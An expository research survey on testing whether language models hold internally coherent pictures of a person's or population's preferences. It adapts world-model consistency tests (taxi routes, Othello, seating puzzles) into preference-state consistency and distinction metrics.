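# Testing whether a model's learned picture of human preferences is internally coherent

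## What it means for a model to have a picture of someone's preferences

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use these models to make choices on someone else's behalf or to estimate what the public wants. Researchers usually check the results against choices that people actually made. Less often, they check whether the model's answers about one person agree with each other, without comparing them to real choices.

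A traveller tells an assistant that she wants to balance price against travel time, and that she would pay somewhat more for a clearly shorter trip. Over many trips, the assistant has predicted her bookings well. She now has to choose between an eight-hour flight at $300 and a five-hour flight at $400. When asked for the most she would pay for each flight, without being shown the fares, the assistant estimates $340 for the eight-hour flight and $470 for the five-hour one. By these estimates, the eight-hour flight is worth $40 more to her than its fare and the five-hour flight $70 more, so she should take the five-hour flight. When asked instead how much the five-hour flight's fare would have to change for her to find the two offers equally good, the assistant estimates that it would have to fall by $25, which implies that she should take the eight-hour flight. The figures are invented, but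 the two questions come from *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), which found reversals of this kind in 5 of 18 flight comparisons for one model and in none for two others.

A model's *picture of preferences* is whatever in the model produces its judgments about what a given person or group wants. That person or group is the *target*. The definition does not assume that the model stores the picture in any particular way, or that the picture is a single thing.

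### Preference relations, utilities and scores

Choice theory starts from a preference relation, which records which of two options a chooser prefers, or that she is indifferent between them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) sets out the two conditions theorists usually place on this relation. Completeness means that for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold over a finite set, we can rank the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and give each a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. This assignment is called a utility function.

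The numbers in a plain utility function carry order and nothing else: 3, 2, 1 does the same work as 900, 2, 1. Money adds something. If U(x) is the dollar value of flight x to the traveller, and an offer is worth the flight's value minus its fare, then the gap between two offers is a definite sum. From the maximum prices in the example, the short flight wins by

$$(470 - 400) - (340 - 300) = 30$$

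dollars, while the direct question put it 25 dollars behind. No dollar values for the two flights can produce both answers. (Economists call the assumption that fares simply subtract *quasi-linearity*. It leaves out, for instance, a traveller whose budget runs out.)

Choices are also noisy. A language model usually draws its answer at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question may return $460 on one occasion and $480 on the next. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, builds noise in. It gives each option a score θ and sets

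$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

When two options have equal scores, the chooser has a 50% chance of picking either one. If the scores differ by 1, she picks the higher-scored option about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The formula also implies that a chooser with perfectly orderly scores will still contradict herself often when the options have close scores, and rarely when their scores are far apart.

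### Whose preferences a test measures

A claim that a model has consistent preferences could be about the model's own choices, its judgments about a described person, or its judgments about a population. Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others without further argument.

An experimenter can measure a model's own choices by asking it to choose between options without reference to any other person. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they picked. The models tended to choose technical tasks over real estate tasks, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two jokes was funnier. Neither result shows what a model would predict about a particular user who likes puns.

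To get a model's judgment about a particular person, a tester gives it a description of that person or some record of their behaviour, and asks what they would choose. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face new lotteries for them. The experiment compared using those instructions with letting the agent learn from the person's choices. People whose choices strayed furthest from standard theory seemed to gain most when the agent learned from their choices.

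A single sentence in the prompt can determine whether a model expresses its own preferences or its judgment of a user's. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models themselves would pay for hotel features, explicitly not as a simulation of human guests, and found that adding information about a user could shift the estimates a great deal. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) therefore distinguishes the user's preferences, the agent's initial preferences and the alignment between them. An agent never observes what the user wants, so it relies on proxies such as the prompt, past behaviour and demographic details. If it books the wrong hotel, it may have misread the user or followed a preference of its own. The preferences a model represents for someone else need not resemble its own. For example, *Probing Persona-Dependent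 Preferences in Language Models* (2026) examined personas whose preferences ran against those of the model's default assistant character.

A model's picture of a population's preferences is an estimate of the share of people who would choose each option. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked sixteen models what percentage of a public would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. It scored each model by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate, which was 23 for the best model.

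One can also ask the model to answer as one member of the public after another and count the replies. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with asking for the shares directly, using 59 questions about economics. It measured error as the fraction of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, an open model with instruction training, had an average error of 0.185 when it stated the shares and 0.427 when it played individuals. Its two pictures of the same public must therefore differ by at least 0.24 on average, though some of that gap may come from a second model, which sorted the free-text replies into survey options. Versions without instruction training did better at playing individuals and mostly worse at stating shares.

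Four kinds of system come up again and again in this research, and they do not all have the same target.

A **reward model** gives each response to a prompt a single score, which chatbot developers use to steer training. People, or sometimes other AI systems, mark the better response in each of many pairs, and developers fit the model so that its scores make those choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. When the labels come from many people, the score is meant to represent a population, but a single score cannot represent a public that splits 60 to 40 over two incompatible tastes. Pooling many evaluators also does not recover a neutral human preference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For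 Economics* (2026), the score reflects an aggregation rule that follows from who supplied the labels and how the training weighs them.

An **LLM judge** is a language model that developers ask which of several responses or options is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes a pairwise verdict (A, B or a tie) from a separate score out of ten for each response. With a bare prompt, the judge makes its own choices, which developers often substitute for those of human raters. If the prompt includes a user's profile, the same judge makes judgments about the person described. The traveller's problem also occurs in LLM judges, though no money is involved. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that give one response a lower score than another but still prefer it when comparing the two directly.

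For a personal assistant, the relevant preferences are the user's. The agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) read a person's inbox and profile and then rank flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. Every user in a given task sends the same request, such as one about a meeting in Chicago, so differences in the rankings come from what the agent has read about the user.

A **digital twin** also targets one person. It works from a real individual's responses, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines its task as answering new questions as that person would. The twins in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which drew on more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones. However, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins with a person's full data were barely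 more accurate than twins with only demographics (74.8% against 74.6%), while random answers scored 62.9%. A twin of one person may therefore mostly reflect people with similar demographics.

### Accuracy and coherence

*Accuracy* is how often a model's judgments match the target's actual choices on a set of test cases. *Coherence of the picture* is agreement among the model's own judgments about one target, across different wordings of a question and different ways of reaching it. For example, the traveller's options now include a third flight, which takes six and a half hours and costs $350, and we assume that she always takes the cheaper of any two flights. Assistant A, from the opening example, estimates that she would pay at most $385 for the new flight. Assistant B judges that she wants speed above all.

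| Flights compared | Her choice | A, asked directly | A, from maximum prices | B, asked directly | B, from maximum prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h or 6.5 h | 8 h | 8 h | 8 h | 6.5 h | 6.5 h |
| 6.5 h or 5 h | 6.5 h | 6.5 h | 5 h | 5 h | 5 h |
| 8 h or 5 h | 8 h | 8 h | 5 h | 5 h | 5 h |

A answers all three direct questions correctly, but its two methods agree on only one pair. B's two methods agree on every pair, but they give the wrong answer each time.

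A's record is perfect only because some of its judgments about the traveller were not scored. Its maximum prices are also such judgments, and two of the three choices that follow from them are mistaken. If a person's preferences fit one utility function, two conflicting answers about them prove that at least one is wrong, even when there is no booking to check against, but they do not show which. Ford and colleagues state that their audit measures internal coherence, not faithfulness to the person. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tested the probability judgments of seven models, likewise scores the agreement among a model's own answers separately from their accuracy, because only scoring accuracy requires knowing the truth.

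In real systems too, a model can often contradict itself and still rank items about as well as a more consistent model. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had small models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand, then swapped the order of the texts and asked again. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their overall rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. Gemma's flips were most common between texts of similar difficulty, where a flip has little effect on the ranking, and its steadier verdicts on distant pairs were enough to recover the order. A raw count of contradictions can therefore exaggerate how much they harm the ranking, but contradictions on close pairs still matter for an assistant that has to pick between two similar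 offers.

Incoherence can also occur within a single reply. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) calls a response an "inconsistent violation" if it correctly acknowledges a user's preference and then goes against it. An example would be an assistant that notes a visitor's dislike of jazz and then recommends a jazz club in New Orleans.

The coherence of a model's picture is separate from the *coherence of the preferences pictured*, which depends on whether the target's own choices fit one ordering or utility function. Suppose the traveller chooses the eight-hour flight over the six-and-a-half-hour one, the six-and-a-half-hour flight over the five-hour one, and the five-hour flight over the eight-hour one. No utility function fits these choices. An assistant that predicted all three, however it was asked, would have a coherent picture of incoherent preferences.

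### Acting on the numbers

Agents already turn a person's description of their wishes into numbers and act on those numbers. LISTEN-U, one of two methods in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), has a language model read a traveller's written priorities and propose a weight for price, duration and each other attribute. The program rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1, calculates a weighted total for each flight, and picks the flight with the highest total. The language model then criticises that choice and revises the weights, and the cycle repeats. To check the method, a person with experience of the task wrote down their priorities and ranked some of the options by hand. The method is meant to spare people the work of ranking every option, which would be impractical in one of the tasks, where there were 4,938 possible exam timetables.

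Outside the ranked sample, the choice depends on the assumption that the weights represent something stable. If a differently worded question would have produced different weights, then the programmer's wording has influenced which flight is chosen. Models are also not accurate enough for us to dismiss this concern. In *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which tests 54 models on the daily records of real users, the best model reached 73.2% with ideal access to the relevant memories and 55.0% when it had to work from the long record.

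In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then made 186 deals for real goods, worth just over $4,000, without asking anyone for approval. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic remarked that the agent had modeled his preferences accurately, but that he would have been unlikely to buy the same snowboard twice. A test that scored the agent against his past purchases would have counted this purchase as a success.

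## How world-model tests exposed incoherence behind accurate predictions

Scoring an agent on one familiar choice at a time can hide a bad picture of the world as easily as a bad picture of a shopper. Researchers can demonstrate this with worlds because they can pick one whose rules they know completely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models on the streets of Manhattan, a board game and a small logic puzzle. Here, a *world model* is whatever a model has learned about the states its environment can be in and how one state leads to another. Some models did very well on the usual tests but still gave different answers about what could happen next in identical situations.

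### States, continuations and the boundary

The framework starts from a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of moves, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. A forbidden move leads to a permanent reject state. For a taxi ride, the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and the moves are compass directions. The state doesn't include the route taken so far, because that doesn't affect where the taxi can go next.

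A language model assigns a probability to each possible next move, given the moves so far. The model *accepts* a move if that probability is above a small cutoff, and it accepts a longer continuation if it accepts every move in it. It has recovered the world if it accepts exactly the continuations that the rules allow after every history. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model has recovered the world if it gets every next move right after every history. They also used a simplified Connect-4 to show that a model can get nearly every next move right and still have recovered almost nothing.

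Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns and continue until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column, so the state is just the number of disks in each column. Consider a predictor that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It can go wrong only when some column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 disks, and the share of states with no full column is

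$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

In over 99% of states, then, any move the predictor picks is legal, although it has no information about the board.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, explains why the usual test misses this. In an automaton with no redundant states, for any two states there is at least one continuation that the rules allow from one and forbid from the other. That continuation may be long. Suppose boards P and Q have plenty of room and are identical except that column 1 has three free spaces on P and two on Q. Any one move is legal on both boards, and so is dropping two disks into column 1, but a third disk in that column fits only on P.

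The *Myhill–Nerode interior* of the pair is the set of continuations that are legal from both boards. The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* is the set of continuations that are legal from P but not from Q, each cut off at the first move where the boards differ. Here 1, 1, 1 is on the boundary, and so is 1, 4, 1, 1. The interior can be enormous. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest boundary sequence has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

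### Compression and distinction

The proposed metrics compare the true boundary with the one implied by the model. Take two histories, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $D_{\text{true}}$ be all the continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B_{\text{true}}$ the boundary, which keeps only the shortest of these. Let $D_{\text{model}}$ and $B_{\text{model}}$ be the same sets for the continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

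$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{true}} \cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}} \cap D_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model picks up, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

To measure *sequence compression*, the tester chooses two different histories that end in the same state. The same continuations are valid after both, so the model is wrong if it accepts a continuation after only one of them. The pair scores 0 if the model makes this mistake and 1 if it doesn't. To measure *sequence distinction*, the tester chooses histories that end in different states and reports precision and recall. Neither metric is enough alone. For example, the predictor that ignores the Connect-4 board treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression but zero distinction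 recall.

A taxi ride has too many possible continuations to list, so for the compression test the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history in each pair and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. A pair fails if the model rejects even one of them, so more samples could have lowered the scores but not raised them.

### The Manhattan taxi rides

The main experiment used records of taxi trips from early 2014 and a street graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers built three training sets, writing each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first set contained the shortest route for each recorded trip. The second contained shortest routes after the researchers added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third replaced the recorded trips with random walks of 3 to 100 moves.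 The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch on each set.

The models did very well on standard tests. They produced valid routes between new pairs of origins and destinations 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-paths model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe, a small classifier trained to identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity, was also usually right.

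| Training set | Rides, millions | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 | almost 100% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 | almost 100% | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 | almost 100% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walks model distinguished between states almost perfectly, but for half of the states, the continuations it accepted depended on how the taxi had arrived. The same model scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn, because its inconsistencies appeared only later in the route.

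These scores depend heavily on the cutoff for accepting a move, which was 1% in the main results. Lowering the cutoff to 0.01% raised the random-walks model's compression score from 0.50 to 0.79, and its distinction recall was still 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. No cutoff in the study gave perfect scores on everything, so the model had not fully recovered the map. But a compression score of 0.79 is a much milder result than 0.50, so anyone who reuses the test has to justify their cutoff.

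To see what map the routes implied, the researchers generated 6,400 rides from each model and tried to draw a street network that fitted them. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a ride could not be explained otherwise, which favoured the model. The random-walks model's map still contained streets running in impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that heads east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct rides at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these rides was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

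They then tested the models with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Share of rides still valid, by chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
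| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Rides in the shortest-paths set averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides that long would include at least one, and roughly a third of the model's rides failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make a ride fail in most cases. The random-walks model did far better, but only 51% of its rides stayed valid when the researchers forced its lowest-ranked legal turn at 75% of turns.

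### Is the map wrong, or does the model lose its place?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later disputed what the random-walks result means. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they found a faithful map inside the same model. For 99.6% of the intersections they observed, they could read the taxi's position from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy. The model also uses these internal patterns to choose its moves. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the pattern for another intersection, the model's next move was correct for the substituted intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes.

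On their account, the model's map is sound, but the model sometimes fails to track where it is on the map. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one fades when a ride is already long and still far from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides. They make up 5.4% in the kind of rides used to reconstruct the map, where they account for 57% of the cases in which a ride left the street network.

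Their check on compression weakens the original interpretation most. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, the model's activity represented the taxi at the correct shared intersection after both histories, even in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they kept the same histories but moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The metric therefore largely measured how difficult the rest of the ride was.

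This defence applies to only one of the three models, the one trained on random walks. In the two trained on shortest or noisy shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections, so the criticism that their maps are poor still applies. Even for the random-walks model, artificially strengthening the position signal raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69. A failed compression test therefore shows that the model's behaviour is inconsistent, but finding out whether the map is bad or the model uses a good map badly requires looking inside the network.

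Short training also explains some of the incoherence. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the same random walks for six passes over the data, where the original study had made one. A standard transformer then scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its rides remained valid when random detours were forced at 75% of turns. Their own method, which also trains the network to predict its next internal state, reached 0.71 and 95%. But a third method, which learns to predict several moves jointly, scored only 0.32 on compression and still kept 87% of rides valid. Vafa and colleagues had supported their metrics by showing that they agreed with the detour results. That agreement evidently doesn't hold for every training method, so a low compression score is weak evidence that a model will fail under detours.

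Training a model to merge histories can also lead it to merge ones that should stay separate. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny world with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model trained to predict only the next step learned the steps it had seen. Because C and D both lead to E, a model also trained to predict two steps ahead gave more weight to a step from A to D, which never occurs.

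### Othello and the seating puzzles

The contrast between training sets is even sharper in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both predict legal moves well. On compression, which compares openings that reach the same board through different move orders, the championship model scored 0.00 and the synthetic model 0.98. Their distinction recall was 0.27 and 1.00, respectively. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' own, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic model 97%.

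Championship players avoid bad moves and shortest routes contain no detours, so a model can predict such data well while seeing few of the positions that bad moves or detours lead to. This plausibly explains both results, though the training sets also differ in size. It matters for models of people because everyday choices are also a narrow sample of the choices people might face.

The third test gave large language models a seating puzzle they had not been trained on. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "A is in seat 1" or "B is two seats away from C" narrow down the possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible, and a new statement is valid if it is true in at least one of them. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so a coherent solver must accept "A is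 two seats away from C" after either pair.

The eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, solved between 77% and 100% of the puzzles in which the statements fixed every seat. GPT-4 solved them all, but its compression score was 0.21. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest compression score, 0.53, and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57. The researchers tried only five continuations per pair because they had to pay for each query. Trying more would probably have exposed further failures.

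Current models are much stronger, so these figures should not be used to judge them. The closest recent evidence comes from *Grid-Bench* (2026), which gives a model a small grid world and a list of events and has it report the complete resulting state. All six tested models could reproduce the starting state almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were exactly correct 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. Every model sometimes gave a correct later state after an incorrect earlier one in the same history, so the errors did not simply accumulate. However, *Grid-Bench* measures accuracy, not whether a model gives matching answers after two histories that lead to the same state.

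### The inductive bias probe

Compression and distinction test a model on the task it was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model generalises when it learns something new. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data would allow many. If a model has learned to represent Othello games by their board positions, then after a few examples of a new fact about boards, it should treat any two games that reach the same board alike.

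The tester first chooses a world model to test for, written as a function φ that gives the state for each input x. For a world with finitely many states, the tester then assigns each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, draws 100 labelled examples, and trains the model briefly on them. The resulting model $\hat m_D$ predicts labels for inputs it has not seen. There is no correct answer for a state that was missing from the examples, so the tester does not score accuracy. After repeating this with 100 different datasets D, the tester calculates two quantities:

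$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

R-IB measures how consistently the model gives the same label to inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes between states. The reported scores are rescaled so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

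Even for a token moving along a line of five positions, where every model's top prediction was always legal, a transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. On Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an identical network that had not been trained on any games. But when both networks were then trained to predict which colour had more tiles, the one already trained on Othello games reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. A model can therefore score low on the probe and still have learned a good deal that transfers to other tasks.

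Further analysis suggested that the networks tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. This grouping is enough to predict the next move. When one model was trained further to reproduce the board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

For the best-known result, the researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). In Newtonian mechanics, a solar system's state consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers briefly trained the model on simple functions of that state, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

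The researchers also trained the model to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law makes proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ for two masses a distance r apart. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't include distance. Applied to a simple predictor with access to the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times. In a smaller test, three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given ten force values per system, without being told what they were, and mostly predicted the rest poorly.

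Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the way the data represented space. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. A transformer given 100 past positions then encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the forces less well. When given only two past positions, it encoded the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, which requires only the planet's position and velocity.

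The ellipse-fitting network also made the more accurate predictions. It had learned Kepler's account of the orbits, which is consistent, but it would have looked deficient in a test for Newton's forces. A failed probe is therefore evidence that a model doesn't use the world model the tester proposed, but it may use another that nobody tested. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the tester to specify a world model in advance.

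### What the tests need

Some researchers have tried to test consistency in worlds that no one can describe with an automaton. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examines systems that generate video of a scene as a camera moves. The camera turns away from an object and back, and the tester checks whether the object returns in the right place and condition. Clips generated with a fixed camera almost never allowed this check, while about 40% of those with a sideways turn did. Footage quality was a poor guide to the result. The system that best followed camera instructions was the worst at restoring the scene.

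This test doesn't require a full list of states, but it does require knowing what should be there when the camera returns. The taxi tests also require a known state, which the street graph supplies as an intersection and a destination, and at least two routes to that state to compare. They need a rule for which continuations are valid, too, to distinguish a real difference between two states from one that exists only in the model. The inductive bias probe replaces this rule with labels that depend only on the state, but it still requires a known state and at least two routes to it. No one has a comparable graph of a traveller's preferences, so anyone adapting these tests to preferences must first decide when two different histories with her should lead to the same predictions.

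## When two histories should yield the same prediction about a user

Two taxi routes lead to the same state when they end at the same intersection with the same destination. Similarly, two histories of a traveller are equivalent when they justify the same predictions about what she will choose. Such histories may look very different, so we need a definition that doesn't depend on surface similarity.

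### The preference state

A *history* is the evidence about a user so far: the menus she has seen, what she chose from each, and anything she has said about her wishes. An *ideal observer* knows what kinds of user exist, how common each kind is and how each kind chooses. The observer updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each kind of user by how likely that kind was to produce the new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

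$$P(c \mid h, e, m) = P(c \mid h', e, m)$$

for every menu m, every option c on it, and any further evidence e that might arrive first. Equivalent histories lead to the same *preference state*, which is everything in a history that bears on predicting the user's later choices.

This definition adapts an older idea from the study of random processes. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) treats two pasts as equivalent when they give the same probabilities for every future, and extends the idea to systems that turn inputs into outputs. Here the inputs are menus and the outputs are choices. The comparison has to be between probabilities because a person's next choice is only more or less likely, unlike a taxi's next move, which is either legal or forbidden.

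No tester can try every menu after every possible piece of evidence, but some predictions determine the rest. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) describes a system's state as a list of predictions about tests one could run on it, and calls a set of tests a *core set* if the predictions for those tests are enough to work out the predictions for all other tests.

### Three kinds of traveller

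Suppose every menu offers a cheap flight and a fast one, and there are three equally common kinds of traveller. Bargain hunters choose the cheap flight with probability 0.9, hurried travellers with probability 0.1, and undecided travellers with probability 0.5. A traveller chooses the cheap flight once and the fast flight once. The probability of those two choices, in that order, is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

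for the three kinds respectively. Dividing each by their sum, 0.43, gives the observer's new probabilities, about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The probability that she takes the cheap flight next is then

$$0.21 \times 0.9 + 0.21 \times 0.1 + 0.58 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

If she had chosen the fast flight first, the same numbers would appear in the products in reverse order, so the result would be the same.

| Choices so far | Bargain hunter | Hurried | Undecided | Cheap next time | Cheap next two times |
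|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Cheap | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Fast | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Cheap, then fast | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Fast, then cheap | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The table also shows why the definition mentions further evidence. The observer gives the cheap flight a probability of 0.50 both before seeing any choices and after seeing one of each kind, but these are different states. If the traveller then takes the cheap flight, the prediction rises to 0.71 in the first case and only to 0.63 in the second, because her mixed choices have already given the observer some reason to think she is undecided. In this small world, the last two columns form a core set because together they fix the probabilities of all three kinds of traveller, and so every other prediction.

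A model might give the cheap flight a probability of 0.70 after "fast, then cheap" and 0.30 after "cheap, then fast". Its average prediction would be exactly right, at 0.50, but it would be wrong after each history. Accuracy would not reveal these errors. Travellers with either history take the cheap flight half the time, so the model's best guess and the ideal observer's would both be right half the time. The model's two probabilities are close to the 0.71 and 0.29 that the table gives after a single choice, as if the earlier choice had almost no effect on its predictions.

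Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, worked out what such order effects cost. They measure a prediction by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If b is the ideal prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the evidence comes in order g, and q̄ the average of those predictions, then

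$$\text{average of } \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

where KL is the extra log loss from using the model's prediction instead of the ideal one, and J, which is never negative, is the part due to relying on a single order. In our example the average prediction is perfect, so its term is zero and the whole cost is J, about 0.13 bits per choice on top of the 1 bit that even the ideal observer loses.

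Chlon and colleagues argue that order effects don't show that a model is a poor predictor, since the extra loss they cause can be small. After 256 random binary symbols, the extra loss on a single prediction was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion one. But an assistant seldom has 256 observations of one person choosing between the same two things. A traveller also makes her choices in only one order, so errors that would cancel out across many orders can still affect the model's prediction about her.

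### Scoring the two tests

A model has *state consistency* if it makes the same predictions after two histories that lead to the same state. It has *state distinction* if its predictions differ where they should after histories that lead to different states. These properties play the roles that sequence compression and sequence distinction played in the taxi experiments.

Both tests need a measure of how far apart two predictions are. One simple choice is total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all the options on the menu and halves the sum:

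$$d(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{c} |p(c) - q(c)|$$

Predictions of 0.70 and 0.30 for the cheap flight are 0.40 apart. If a tester can't see the model's probabilities and has to estimate them from repeated answers, two estimates will usually differ even when nothing has changed. The score should therefore subtract the distance that mere resampling produces:

$$\Delta(h, h', m) = d\big(\hat q(h, m),\, \hat q(h', m)\big) - d\big(\hat q_1(h, m),\, \hat q_2(h, m)\big)$$

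Here q̂ is the share of answers for each option, and q̂₁ and q̂₂ are two separate estimates after the same history. All the estimates use the same number of answers. For the model above, chance would produce a gap of about 0.12 with 20 answers per estimate, leaving a score of about 0.28. With 500 answers, chance would produce a gap of about 0.02, leaving a score of about 0.38. The subtraction understates the gap when the real gap is large, but it keeps testers from mistaking a noisy model for an inconsistent one.

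*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for text classification, where the change was to the order of the answer options. Repeating a request unchanged moved the predicted probabilities by 0.016 to 0.042 on average, depending on the dataset. Reordering the options moved them by 0.062 to 0.168 for one model and by 0.450 to 0.554 for the other.

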